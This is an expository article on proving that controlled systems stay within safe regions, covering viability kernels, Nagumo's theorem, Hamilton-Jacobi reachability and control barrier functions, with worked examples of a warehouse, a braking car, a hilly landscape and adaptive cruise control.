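# Proving that an adaptive system stays within a region of safe states: viability kernels, control barrier functions and their limits

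## What it means to guarantee that a system stays in a region

Set invariance, a topic in control theory and the theory of differential equations, concerns whether a changing system stays inside a given region of states. Engineers use it when leaving the region even once would be a failure, such as a car hitting the one in front or a robot's battery running flat far from its charger. A proof of invariance covers every course the system could take under stated assumptions, which no number of test runs can do. The same mathematics applies, with more difficulty, to adaptive systems, whose parameters, controller or code change while they run.

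### States that are allowed and states that are safe

A warehouse is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Blanchini and Miani (2008), in *Set-Theoretic Methods in Control*, describe one whose stock x changes from day k to the next by

x(k+1) = x(k) − d(k) + u(k).

This equation describes the system's *dynamics*, the rule for how it changes from one day to the next. The *input* u is the amount the manager chooses to produce, at most 4 units a day. The *disturbance* d is the amount customers take. The manager does not choose it and knows only that it is between 1 and 3 units. The *state* is the list of quantities that, together with the inputs and disturbances to come, determines how the system evolves. Here it is a single number, the stock.

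Suppose the shelves hold 4 units and all customer demand must be met. The *constraint set*, meaning all the states the designer allows, is then 0 ≤ x ≤ 4. The manager can keep the stock within this set from any starting state in it. The manager produces enough to bring the total to 4, customers take 1 to 3 units, and between 1 and 3 remain.

If goods take a day to arrive, the stock alone no longer determines what happens next, so the state must include both the stock x and the quantity q already in transit. The constraint is unchanged. An empty warehouse with nothing in transit satisfies it this morning but will break it by evening, whatever the manager orders, because today's order arrives tomorrow. A full warehouse with 4 more units in transit will also break it, whatever the manager orders, because its shelves will overflow.

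The stock is guaranteed to stay between 0 and 4 only if x + q starts between 3 and 5. Below 3, a day of heavy demand leaves customers unserved, and above 5, a day of light demand leaves more stock than the shelves can hold. From any start in this range, ordering 6 − x − q units each day keeps the stock within its limits forever. By the next morning, the stock is between 0 and 4, and stock plus goods on the road equals 6 minus the day's demand, which is again between 3 and 5.

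The part of that band that meets the constraint is a *safe set*, a region inside the constraint set that a method certifies the system will not leave. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) gives the general relation as S ⊆ S\* ⊆ C. Any certified set S lies within the largest possible one, S\* (called the "viability kernel" when there are no disturbances), which lies within the constraint set C. In robot navigation, S\* is typically smaller than C because the robot cannot avoid a later failure from some states that satisfy the constraint now.

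### Who moves first

A set is *forward invariant* if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it at all later times. This definition suits a system with no choices left to make, such as the warehouse once the manager has committed to the ordering rule. When choices remain, the relevant property is *controlled invariance*, which means that from every state in the set, some admissible choice of inputs keeps the state in the set. Whether such a set exists depends on which inputs are admissible. If the original warehouse, without the delay, could produce only 2 units a day while demand might run at 3 every day, no set of safe stock levels would be controlled invariant, since any stock would eventually run out.

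When there is a disturbance, the order of "some" and "every" can determine whether a system can be kept safe. If the shelves in the delayed warehouse hold 3 units instead of 4, x + q must lie between 3 and 4 each morning. A manager who orders before the day's customers arrive needs some order that works for every demand. To stay within the limits, x + q plus the new order must be at least 6 if demand is heavy and at most 5 if it is light. No order meets both conditions, so the safe set is empty. A manager who orders in the evening, after counting the day's sales, needs only that for every demand, some order works. Ordering exactly what customers took keeps x + q constant, so the warehouse can run forever.

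Blanchini and Miani draw a related distinction in their version without the delay. The manager may fix a whole production plan in advance, react each day to the stock, or react to both the stock and the current demand. If demand is known beforehand, all three policies can achieve the same results. If demand is uncertain, reacting to the stock can keep it between 0 and 4 indefinitely, but a fixed plan cannot. Under a fixed plan, each day adds 2 units to the spread of possible stocks, so by the third evening the spread is 6 units, wider than the 4-unit range allowed.

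For continuous motion, Derajić treats the disturbance as an opponent in a game who can react instantly to the controller's input but cannot anticipate it. This is cautious because a guarantee that holds against this opponent also holds against any less informed one, though the safe set may be smaller than necessary.

### Nagumo's theorem

Most physical systems move continuously, and their dynamics take the form ẋ = f(x), where ẋ is the velocity of the state, the direction and speed at which it is changing. Checking forward invariance from the definition would mean solving this equation from every starting point and for all time. In 1942 the mathematician Mitio Nagumo found a condition that avoids this. For a region with a smooth boundary, the condition only has to be checked on the boundary.

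Describe the region by a function h that is non-negative inside it, zero on its boundary and negative outside. Write ∇h for the gradient of h, the vector that points in the direction in which h increases fastest. Along the motion, h then changes at the rate ḣ(x) = ∇h(x) · f(x). As Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) state the theorem in *Control Barrier Functions*, the region h(x) ≥ 0 is forward invariant exactly when

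ḣ(x) ≥ 0 at every point where h(x) = 0,

provided that h is smooth and its gradient is nowhere zero on the boundary.

At each point on the boundary, the gradient is perpendicular to the boundary and points inward. Since its dot product with the velocity is non-negative there, the velocity points either inward or along the boundary. A continuous trajectory can leave the region only by crossing the boundary, where the velocity never points outward.

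Blanchini and Miani give an example with two state variables, ẋ₁ = −x₁ + αx₂ and ẋ₂ = −βx₁ − x₂, where α and β are unknown constants between 0 and 1. For the disc of radius 1, take h = 1 − x₁² − x₂². Differentiating gives ḣ = 2(x₁² + x₂²) − 2(α − β)x₁x₂. On the circle, the first term equals 2 and x₁x₂ has magnitude at most ½, so ḣ is at least 1. This shows, without solving the equations, that no trajectory leaves the disc for any such α and β. The same approach works for a square, except that at a corner one has to check both edges that meet there.

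The theorem fails without the condition that the gradient is nonzero on the boundary. Suppose a point moves along a line at constant speed, ẋ = 1, and so leaves the region x ≤ 0. With h = −x, the rate ḣ at the boundary is −1, and the test correctly fails. The function h = −x³ describes the same region, but its gradient, −3x², is zero at x = 0. Since ḣ is the gradient times the velocity, it is also zero there, and the test passes even though the point is leaving the region. Ames and colleagues note that an earlier statement of the main theorem on control barrier functions omitted the condition, although its proof relied on it.

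A second assumption is that each starting state has only one trajectory. Nagumo's original theorem, which Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*, establishes only that from each point of the region at least one solution stays inside for a while. If the equation has several solutions from the same point, others may leave. *Lyapunov-like Descriptions of Strong Forward Invariance for Differential Inclusions*, by Goebel, Sanfelice and Teel, gives the example of a system that stands still for x < 0 and moves at speed √x for x ≥ 0. A point at 0 can rest there forever, but x = t²/4 also solves the equation and immediately leaves the region x ≤ 0. The usual way to make solutions unique is to assume that f is locally Lipschitz, which means roughly that the velocity never changes infinitely steeply from one state to the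 next. Controllers that switch abruptly can violate this assumption, so it is worth checking in practice.

For a system with inputs, the boundary test requires that some admissible input make ḣ non-negative wherever h = 0. Derajić points out that engineers seldom enforce the test in this form because it restricts the input only on an infinitely thin surface, which the system may reach at full speed. A control barrier function (CBF) extends the restriction to the whole region by limiting how fast h can fall, and the limit tightens as the system approaches the boundary.

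### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists arrived at a very similar argument for programs. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) considered a buffer with room for b messages, which one process fills and another empties. To prove that the number n of messages always satisfies 0 ≤ n ≤ b, Lamport showed that this condition holds at the start and that every step of either process preserves it. A property that meets both requirements is an *inductive invariant*, which Ghorbal and Sogokon (2020), in *Characterizing Positively Invariant Sets*, describe as the computer science counterpart of a forward invariant set.

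The bound 0 ≤ n ≤ b is not inductive by itself. If the buffer is full and the producer has somehow already passed its check for free space, the bound holds but the next step breaks it. Lamport therefore attached stronger conditions to each point in the program to rule out such situations, and derived the bound from those conditions. The bound corresponds to the warehouse's constraint set, and the stronger conditions correspond to its safe set.

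The same paper introduced a distinction that both fields now use. A *safety* property states that something will not happen, and a *liveness* property that something must happen. Alpern and Schneider (1985) defined both precisely in *Defining Liveness*, treating a property as a set of infinite executions. If an execution violates a safety property, it does so by some identifiable point, after which no continuation can satisfy the property. With a liveness property, every finite beginning can be continued so that the property holds, so observing a system for a finite time can never reveal a violation. They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For instance, "the program ends with the right answer" combines "it never ends with a wrong answer" and "it ends".

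Invariance is purely a safety property, because a trajectory that leaves its region does so at a definite moment, and returning later does not undo the violation. But a proof of invariance does not show that the system will accomplish anything. Lamport's buffer proof holds even if only one of the two processes ever runs. A delivery robot that never leaves its charger satisfies every constraint on collisions and battery charge. Proving that the robot will deliver parcels requires a separate argument for progress, which in control theory usually means showing that the state converges to a target.

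### From Nagumo to control barrier functions

Other mathematicians, including Bony and Brezis around 1970, rediscovered Nagumo's condition several times. From the mid-1970s the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed viability theory, which extended the subject from systems that run by themselves to systems with inputs, and so from invariance to controlled invariance. In 2004 Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie introduced barrier certificates for hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with sudden switches. A barrier certificate is a function whose sign separates the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones, and it proves safety when there are no inputs left to choose. Ames and colleagues remark that Prajna and Jadbabaie also seem to have found Nagumo's theorem independently. A first version for systems with inputs followed in 2007, but it in effect required that h never decrease,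 which is stricter than necessary because it forbids the system to move any closer to the boundary. The modern CBF of the 2010s dropped that requirement.

### What a guarantee depends on

Every guarantee of this sort is relative to four things: a model, a specification, a proof or computation, and a horizon.

The warehouse proof assumes that goods take exactly one day to arrive and that customers never want more than 3 units. If a truck is late, the guarantee no longer holds, and nothing in the proof would reveal this. Adaptive systems are even harder to guarantee because they keep changing after they have been modeled. The specification can also be wrong, even if the model is perfect. For example, keeping the stock between 0 and 4 units doesn't help if the goods have spoiled, because the constraint set doesn't include spoilage.

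We can get from a model and specification to a verdict through a proof by hand, an algorithm or a numerical approximation, and these deserve different degrees of trust. When the dynamics are polynomials and polynomial inequalities describe the region, Ghorbal and Sogokon give procedures that decide exactly whether the system stays in the region. By contrast, Derajić warns that a safety function learned by a neural network is not automatically a certificate, because a small error on sampled states guarantees nothing about the states in between.

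Failing to find a certificate does not prove danger either. In *On the Converse Safety Problem for Differential Inclusions*, Maghenem and Sanfelice construct a system with an equilibrium at the centre of infinitely many nested circular orbits, where trajectories between the circles spiral outward. A system started at the centre stays there, so it is safe even if every other point counts as unsafe. However, no continuous barrier function of the state alone can certify this. The function would have to be positive on every circle and could not increase from one circle to the next one out, so it could not approach zero towards the centre. A barrier function that also depends on time can certify that the system is safe.

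The horizon is the length of time that the guarantee covers. If a controller plans ten seconds ahead and finds no collision, a collision could still occur in the eleventh second, and a twenty-second plan has the same limitation after its last second. The standard solution is to require that each plan end in a controlled invariant set, from which a safe continuation always exists. A guarantee for all future time also needs a separate argument that the solution exists for that long. For ẋ = x², the whole number line is trivially forward invariant, but Goebel and colleagues point out that every solution with a positive start goes to infinity in finite time. Ames and colleagues accordingly define forward invariance only over the interval on which the solution exists.

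## A car on a hill and the computation of its viability kernel

A few lines of arithmetic were enough to find the largest safe set for the warehouse, but most systems need a computer. The problem of a car heading for a wall is simple enough to solve both by hand and by computer, which makes it a good check on the computer method.

The *viability kernel* of a constraint set K is the set of states in K from which at least one choice of inputs keeps the system in K forever. Monnet, Ninin and Jaulin (2016), in *Computing an Inner and an Outer Approximation of the Viability Kernel*, write it as

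Viab(K) = {x ∈ K : for some input signal u, φ(t, x, u) ∈ K for all t ≥ 0},

where φ(t, x, u) is the state that the system reaches at time t if it starts at x and receives u. One good choice of inputs is enough. If every choice has to work, the result is the *invariance kernel*, which Maggiore, Rawn and Lehn, in *Invariance Kernels of Single-Input Planar Nonlinear Systems*, compute for systems with two state variables. The difference can be large. If a driver can only coast or brake, the viability kernel contains every state from which the car can stop before the wall. The invariance kernel contains only parked cars, because a driver who never brakes will hit the wall from any distance.

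The *regulation map* gives, for each state in the kernel, the inputs that keep the state there. Well inside the kernel, every input qualifies for the moment. On the boundary, only inputs that don't push the state outward qualify, which is the condition in Nagumo's theorem. *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2023) states the condition in a form that also covers boundaries with corners, where a gradient may not exist. The *exit time* of a state is the longest time that any choice of inputs can keep the system in K when it starts from that state. It is infinite in the kernel and finite outside it.

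### Braking before a wall

Let d be the distance to the wall, v the speed and a the car's maximum braking rate. The driver chooses a braking rate b between 0 and a, so ḋ = −v and v̇ = −b until the car stops. The constraint is d ≥ 0.

Full braking stops the car after v/a seconds. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers v²/2a. If d is at least v²/2a, the car therefore stops in time and can stay where it is forever. If d is smaller, no driver can save it, because after t seconds of any admissible braking the speed is still at least v − at, and the car covers at least v²/2a before it comes to rest. The viability kernel is exactly

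d ≥ v²/2a.

At 20 m/s with braking of 5 m/s², the car needs 400/10 = 40 m to stop. A car 30 m from the wall at that speed is in an allowed state but cannot avoid a collision. Under full braking it hits the wall after 2 seconds at 10 m/s. With gentler braking it would hit sooner, so the exit time from this state is 2 seconds.

The regulation map follows from h = d − v²/2a, which is zero on the edge of the kernel. Its derivative, ḣ = −v(1 − b/a), is negative for a moving car unless b = a, so at exactly 40 m the driver's only admissible input is b = a, while at 41 m the whole range is admissible. *Safe and Feasible Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bernabei, 2025) plots a similar map for a car that can speed up or slow down by at most 6 m/s², with limits on both position and speed. In one region, no acceleration is feasible. Elsewhere, the binding limit is the car's maximum acceleration, the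 speed limit, or the need to keep later positions within bounds.

The kernel also depends on which input signals the designer allows. *A Method to Construct Viability Kernels for Nonlinear Control Systems*, by Turriff and Broucke, derives kernels by hand for several systems, including an inverted pendulum. One of its examples gives the same parabola as the braking car with a = 1, provided that the controller must pick one extreme input and hold it. In that example, however, the effect of an input changes with the state. At distance 1 and speed √2, which is on the parabola, the input treated as the brake slows the system at rate 1, while the opposite input slows it at 3√2 − 1, or about 3.2. A controller that is free to switch can therefore keep the system safe from some states beyond the parabola.

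### Deleting the doomed states

When a system has finitely many states, a short algorithm finds the kernel. It starts with the whole constraint set and deletes every state from which no input leads to a state still in the set. It repeats this step until a pass deletes nothing.

Suppose that distance and speed are whole numbers, with distances from 0 to 6 and speeds from 0 to 4. At each step the driver either keeps the speed or lowers it by 1, and then the car moves forward by the new speed. From distance 2 and speed 3, written (2, 3), braking leads to (0, 2). That state is in the constraint set, so the first pass keeps (2, 3). The same pass removes (0, 2), because even with braking the car moves 1 further and hits the wall. The second pass then removes (2, 3), because none of its successors remain in the set.

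The table shows the pass in which each state falls. A dash marks a state that survives.

| Speed | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 | d = 5 | d = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 1 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | 1 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | – | – | – | – |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | – |

The fourth pass deletes nothing, and 25 of the 35 states remain. The regulation map follows from these states. At (5, 3) the driver must brake, because holding the speed leads to (2, 3), which satisfies the constraint but makes a later violation unavoidable. At (6, 3) the driver may brake or hold the speed.

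The algorithm always ends, since each pass before the last removes at least one state. Every surviving state has a surviving successor, so the remaining set is controlled invariant. It is also the largest such set in K. The first pass deletes no state from any controlled invariant set inside K, because each state in that set has a successor in it, and the same is true of every later pass. The result is called the *greatest fixed point* of the deletion step, meaning the largest set that the step leaves unchanged. The word "greatest" is needed because the empty set is also a fixed point. With disturbances, only the deletion rule changes, so that a state stays if some input leads to a surviving state whatever the disturbance does.

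In this example, the number of the pass that removes a state equals the state's exit time in steps. The car at (2, 3) can stay within bounds for one step but must leave at the second. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (Tabbara, Badr and Sibai, 2025) proves a related result for grids laid over continuous states. If the paper's upper bound for a cell shows failure at pass k, every trajectory from that cell fails within k steps.

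With infinitely many states, the passes may never end, and each set needs a finite description for a computer to work with it. Linear systems are easier to handle. *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions* (2026) gives exact versions of the iteration for linear systems without free inputs, using polyhedra to describe the sets. The iteration stops when another pass would remove nothing, and the resulting set is exact.

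The usual way to compute a viability kernel for a nonlinear system is on a grid, which can give wrong results. In the table, the state (3, 3) survives because the car covers 2 + 1 = 3 before it stops. A real car with speed 3 and braking 1 needs 3²/2 = 4.5, so it would crash. The error arises because each step of the computation reduces the speed before moving the car. With the opposite order, the car would need 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, and the computation would discard some safe states. Tabbara and colleagues warn that ordinary grid algorithms for viability kernels can err in either direction at any finite resolution, and in particular can label unsafe states safe.

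### Enclosing the kernel from both sides

Monnet and colleagues avoided this problem for a car on a hill, a system whose kernel has no short formula. Their car drives over a hilly landscape with a cliff at each end. With position x₁ and velocity x₂, the dynamics are

ẋ₁ = x₂,
ẋ₂ = −9.81 sin(g′(x₁)) − 0.7x₂ + u,

where g′ is the slope of the landscape g(s) = ½[−(1.1/1.2) cos(1.2s) + (1.2/1.1) cos(1.1s)]. The terms in the second equation are gravity, friction and the engine. The constraint set is 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 12 and −6 ≤ x₂ ≤ 6, and the input u lies between −2 and 2.

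At position 11, gravity pulls the car back from the right-hand cliff with an acceleration of about 5.5, nearly three times the most the engine can provide. A car there moving towards the cliff at speed 6 will still go over it, because stopping within the remaining distance of 1 requires an average deceleration of 6²/2 = 18, and gravity, friction and the engine together provide less than 12.

The computation uses *interval analysis*, which works with ranges instead of single numbers. If x lies between 1 and 2 and y between 3 and 5, then x + y lies between 4 and 7. The computer rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so rounding errors can't push the true value out of the range. Applied to a differential equation, the method takes a box of starting states and returns a region that is guaranteed to contain every trajectory from it. The region is usually larger than the set those trajectories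 cover, but the excess shrinks as the box does.

No simulation can run forever, so the computation starts with small regions where the car can provably stay. The car can stand still at the top of a hill or the bottom of a valley. The method places an ellipse V(x) ≤ 0 around each of several such equilibria and checks that at every point on its edge some input makes ∇V · f(x, u) negative, which means that the input drives the state strictly inward. Each ellipse that passes this check is controlled invariant and so belongs to the kernel. This took 10 seconds on a 2.5 GHz processor.

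They then divided the rest of the constraint set into boxes and tested each one over a fixed stretch of time:

- If some input takes the whole box into the region already proved safe, without leaving the constraint set on the way, the box joins the *inner approximation*. From there the car can reach an ellipse in finite time and then stay in it forever.
- If every possible input takes the whole box out of the constraint set or into boxes already proved doomed, the box is doomed as well.
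- If neither test succeeds, the algorithm cuts the box in two and tries again.

The inner approximation grows outward from the ellipses. The *outer approximation*, which contains every state not yet proved to lie outside the kernel, shrinks inward from the constraint set. The kernel lies between them. At a resolution of 0.1 in both position and velocity, the computation took 1 hour and 23 minutes and left a band of undecided boxes between the two approximations.

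A controller can rely only on the inner approximation, where each state comes with a proof that some input keeps the car on the landscape. The undecided band may contain doomed states, and a controller that treated it as safe could steer the car into one. In the braking example, an engineer who knew only that the required distance was between 35 and 45 m would have to start braking at 45 m. Starting at 35 m would mean relying on the outer estimate, and the car would crash. The outer approximation is still useful for identifying states that no controller can keep safe, where the designer has to change the brakes or the constraints. The gap between the two approximations also limits how much a finer computation could enlarge the inner one.

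These results hold for the stated equations, which include no disturbance, and assume that the program has no bugs. The successor to this program, *ViabKer*, is designed for speed and higher-dimensional problems, and its developers warn that it "comes without any guarantee" and is not for industrial use.

### A margin for every state

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability finds the same set but computes a number for each state instead of a yes or no. It starts from a function ℓ that is non-negative on the constraint set and negative outside it, such as the signed distance to the wall. The *value function* V(x) is the smallest value ℓ takes along the trajectory from x, under the best control and the worst disturbance. The viability kernel, or its counterpart with disturbances, is the set where V ≥ 0.

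For the braking car, V = d − v²/(2a). At 20 m/s and 50 m from the wall, V is 10, because a car braking fully stops 10 m short of the wall. At the same speed and 30 m from the wall, V is −10, because the car would need another 10 m to stop.

In discrete time the computation starts from V₀ = ℓ and repeats

Vₖ₊₁(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u of min over w of Vₖ(f(x, u, w)) },

where w is the disturbance and f gives the next state. *GUARDIAN* (2026), which applies the method to systems that perceive their surroundings through neural networks, defines the maximal safe set from the limit of such an iteration. If ℓ takes only the values 1 and −1, the formula is the deletion algorithm exactly. With distance as the margin, the grid state (2, 3) has value 2 at the start, 0 after one pass and −1 after two, so it drops below zero in the same pass in which it fell from the table.

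In continuous time the recursion becomes a partial differential equation. Without disturbances, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, write it as

0 = min{ ℓ(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max over u of ∇V · f(x, u) },

with V = ℓ at the final time. At each state, either the margin now is the smallest the system will have, or the value stays constant along the best trajectory. Full braking, for instance, leaves d − v²/2a unchanged until the car stops. The equation also yields a controller, namely the input that maximises ∇V · f.

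A solver works backward from the final time, so after it has covered T seconds, a non-negative value guarantees safety only for T seconds. The usual remedy is to continue until V stops changing, and *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses this converged function. Choi and colleagues note that over an infinite horizon the value function can be discontinuous and the equation can have more than one solution. Multiplying later margins by a discount factor restores continuity and uniqueness, but Tabbara and colleagues point out that the discounted margins shrink to zero over time, so every safe state has a value of exactly zero and no positive lower bound can certify it. They therefore omit the discount when the task is only to avoid failure.

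### What each extra dimension costs

A grid with 100 points per dimension has 10⁴ cells for a system with two state variables and 10¹² for one with six. At 4 bytes per cell, the smaller grid takes 40 kilobytes of memory and the larger one 4 terabytes. A quadrotor with 13 state variables would need 10²⁶ cells. According to *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance*, grid methods are practical only in fewer than six dimensions.

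Faster hardware makes small problems much quicker to solve. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) describes a solver that runs on graphics processors and computes a three-dimensional pursuit problem 112 times a second. A robot can then recompute its safe set when the wind or the road surface changes. A four-dimensional problem takes 16 milliseconds with 31 grid points per axis and 0.22 seconds with 51. The computation still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and Weekly and Bayen write that "we only move the constants". At 51 points per axis, a six-dimensional table would need about 70 gigabytes, and their card has 20 gigabytes. They also advise treating a thin band along the computed boundary as uncertain, because lower-precision arithmetic can flip cells there between safe and unsafe.

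Restricting the computation to the states that need it also helps. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026) starts from a value function that is nearly right and updates only some of the states at each pass. If the process converges in a fixed environment, it recovers the kernel of the initial candidate set, up to the resolution of the grid. Tabbara and colleagues instead compute lower and upper bounds for each cell that hold for every state in it, then split only the undecided cells. Their bounds are sound at any resolution. They tested the method mainly on the related task of reaching a target while avoiding an obstacle. On a laptop, it settled 97.7% of the state space of a two-dimensional system in about 5 minutes and 94.3% of a four-dimensional one in 32 minutes. On a five-dimensional model of a bicycle, it ran out of memory after settling 11.5%.

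Beyond that, researchers mostly replace the grid with a neural network that approximates V. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) describes networks trained for systems with up to 80 dimensions. For a 13-dimensional quadrotor that must fly through a gate, training took about an hour. The network labelled as safe only 0.14% of the starting states from which the quadrotor failed. But more than 95% of random starts ended in failure, many because gravity made a violation unavoidable, so these errors make up 3 or 4% of the states labelled safe. A statistical test then identified a slightly smaller set in which, with very high confidence, at most 1% of states lead to a violation. These results are useful evidence about a controller, but a viability kernel allows no failures, and the results cover only a finite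 horizon.

Error rates of this kind can hide large mistakes. Lee and colleagues compared methods on a 40-dimensional system whose true boundary is known. An earlier method, MPC-DeepReach, did best by volume, with only 0.25% of its predicted safe set unsafe. But in 100 two-dimensional slices, its boundary had the wrong number of curves in 72 and was missing altogether in 9. Such slices fill almost none of a 40-dimensional space, so random samples hardly ever land near them. Lee and colleagues' own method got the number of curves wrong in 27 slices and produced a boundary in every slice, but 3% of its predicted safe set was unsafe. They prove that their exact scheme converges to the true value function as its time steps shrink, but the proof does not certify the trained network.

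A neural network can become a certificate if someone proves a bound on its error. If the network is never off by more than ε, then every state to which it gives a value above ε is safe. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) uses this approach. An automated solver searches for a point where the network violates the required accuracy. If it finds one, training continues, and if it proves that none exists, the bound holds everywhere. The tightest bound certified in the reported run was 0.243, which was enough to enclose the true reachable set. When that set consists of the states that lead to failure, the states outside the enclosure form an inner approximation of the safe set. The hard part is now the solver's proof, because no algorithm can decide every question about the nonlinear formulas involved, and even the decidable ones can take a long time.

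## Adaptive cruise control with a control barrier function

A control barrier function (CBF) avoids the computation a grid requires by using a formula instead. The designer proposes a function h that is non-negative on the intended safe set and proves an inequality about it once. While the system runs, the controller only has to enforce that inequality at the current state. The standard example is adaptive cruise control, which holds the driver's chosen speed but slows the car behind slower traffic. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2017) works through this example from the equations of the car to simulations.

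### The headway rule as a barrier

The state consists of the car's own speed v, the lead car's speed v_l and the gap D between them. They change according to

v̇ = (u − F)/M,  v̇_l = a_l,  Ḋ = v_l − v,

where u is the force at the wheels, M the car's mass and F the drag. The lead car's acceleration a_l is a disturbance. With the values that Ames and colleagues use in their simulations, drag slows a car at 25 m/s by only 0.17 m/s², so the calculations below leave it out and treat the car's own acceleration a as the input. This is cautious, since drag helps the car to brake.

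The safety rule is a time headway: the gap must be at least the distance the car covers in 1.8 seconds. Drivers may know it as keeping a distance of "half the speedometer", because at 90 km/h, which is 25 m/s, it requires 45 m. As a barrier it reads

h = D − 1.8v.

This rule allows a gap of zero at a standstill, so *Correctness Guarantees for the Composition of Lane Keeping and Adaptive Cruise Control* (Xu, Grizzle and colleagues, 2016) adds a fixed minimum distance to the rule.

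A smooth function h is a control barrier function if there is a continuous, strictly increasing function α with α(0) = 0 such that, at every state in a region containing the safe set, some admissible input achieves

ḣ ≥ −α(h).

The simplest choice is α(h) = γh, where γ is a positive constant, so the maximum rate at which h may fall is proportional to h. If a model error carries the system slightly outside the set, h is negative and the inequality makes it rise again. In their 2019 survey, Ames and colleagues cite this as a practical advantage, since noise will sometimes push a real system over the boundary.

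### One decision of the filter

Suppose the car is travelling at 25 m/s, the lead car holds a steady 15 m/s, the gap is 60 m and α(h) = 0.5h. Then h = 60 − 45 = 15, and

ḣ = v_l − v − 1.8a = −10 − 1.8a.

The inequality requires ḣ ≥ −7.5, so a can be at most −2.5/1.8 = −1.39 m/s². A *safety filter* makes the smallest change to the controller's input that meets the safety condition. If the cruise controller commands an acceleration of 0.5 m/s², the filter replaces it with braking at 1.39 m/s². If the controller commands braking at 2 m/s², the filter leaves the input unchanged.

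At the same speeds and a gap of 45 m, h is zero and the car has to brake at 5.56 m/s² or more. A car that starts with a 60 m gap under this filter never reaches that state. If it brakes exactly as hard as the inequality requires, h decays as 15e^(−t/2), the braking peaks at about 2.0 m/s² after 1.2 seconds, and the car settles at 15 m/s, 27 m behind the lead car.

Ames, Xu and colleagues combine the safety condition with the driver's chosen speed v_d in a *quadratic program*, an optimisation with a quadratic cost and linear constraints. Write V = (v − v_d)² for the squared speed error. At each moment the controller chooses a and an auxiliary number δ to minimise a² + pδ² subject to

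V̇ + cV ≤ δ  (soft: approach the desired speed),
ḣ ≥ −α(h)  (hard: keep the headway).

With δ = 0, the speed error would have to shrink exponentially at rate c. A positive δ relaxes that requirement, with a penalty set by the weight p, but the safety condition cannot be relaxed. In the example, the car brakes at 1.39 m/s² even though the driver has set 30 m/s, and δ is large enough to permit this. If δ had to be zero, the program would have no solution here, because no acceleration both brings the car closer to 30 m/s and keeps the headway. Programs of this type are small enough to solve hundreds of times a second.

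For most of its cruise-control work, the 2017 paper uses an older kind of barrier that grows to infinity at the boundary, B = −log(h/(1 + h)), and requires Ḃ ≤ γ/B. This barrier certifies the interior of the same set but changes when the car brakes. With γ = 1, a car closing at 10 m/s need not slow down until h has fallen to about 1.7 m. The paper reports, from limited experience, that barriers that go to zero at the boundary produced smoother inputs, possibly because the older kind can become arbitrarily steep there. The later literature mostly uses barriers that go to zero.

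### Why the inequality is enough

By the invariance theorem, if h is a CBF, any locally Lipschitz controller whose inputs satisfy ḣ ≥ −α(h) makes the set h ≥ 0 forward invariant. The dynamics must also be locally Lipschitz, and the gradient of h must be nonzero on the boundary. For the headway rule, the gradient is the constant vector (−1.8, 0, 1), so it is nonzero everywhere.

The proof takes one step. On the boundary h = 0, so α(h) = 0 and the inequality reduces to ḣ ≥ 0, which is the condition in Nagumo's theorem. For α(h) = γh a direct argument gives more. The derivative of h·e^(γt) is e^(γt)(ḣ + γh), which is never negative, so

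h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt).

A system that starts inside the set therefore stays inside and takes an infinite time to reach the boundary.

The converse holds for *compact* (closed and bounded) sets. If some locally Lipschitz controller makes such a set forward invariant, and the gradient of h is nonzero on the boundary, then h is a CBF on the set. To construct α, let m(r) be the fastest rate at which h falls under that controller among all states with 0 ≤ h ≤ r, for each r ≥ 0. This rate is finite because the set is compact, and m(0) ≤ 0 by Nagumo's theorem. Some continuous, strictly increasing α with α(0) = 0 is therefore at least as large as m(r) for every r.

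The construction can fail when the set is not compact. Ames, Xu and colleagues give the system ẋ₁ = −x₂/2, ẋ₂ = 1 − x₁³ with h = x₂ − x₁². Its derivative ḣ = x₁h + 1 equals 1 everywhere on the boundary, so the set is forward invariant. But along any curve h = r with r > 0, ḣ goes to minus infinity as x₁ does, so no α can bound it from below. The headway set is also unbounded, because the model puts no upper limit on gaps or speeds. A designer has to restrict both before applying the converse to the car.

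Hirsch, Fernández Fisac and Herbert (2025) point out in *Viscosity CBFs* that Nagumo's theorem is enough to prove invariance. But a filter built on Nagumo's condition alone would let the car close at 10 m/s until the gap was 45 m, then require it to brake at 5.56 m/s² immediately. The CBF spreads that braking over time because it limits how fast the car can approach the boundary of the safe set.

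Hirsch and colleagues also show that a valid CBF does not guarantee a usable Lipschitz controller. For example, suppose a point moves on a line with ẋ = u, where u can only be −1 or +1, and h = 1 − x². Choosing the input that points towards the centre gives ḣ = 2|x|, so h is a CBF. But a Lipschitz controller cannot jump between −1 and +1, so it must use the same input everywhere, and the point leaves the interval [−1, 1] within two seconds. A controller that switches direction keeps the point inside, but the theorem does not cover it.

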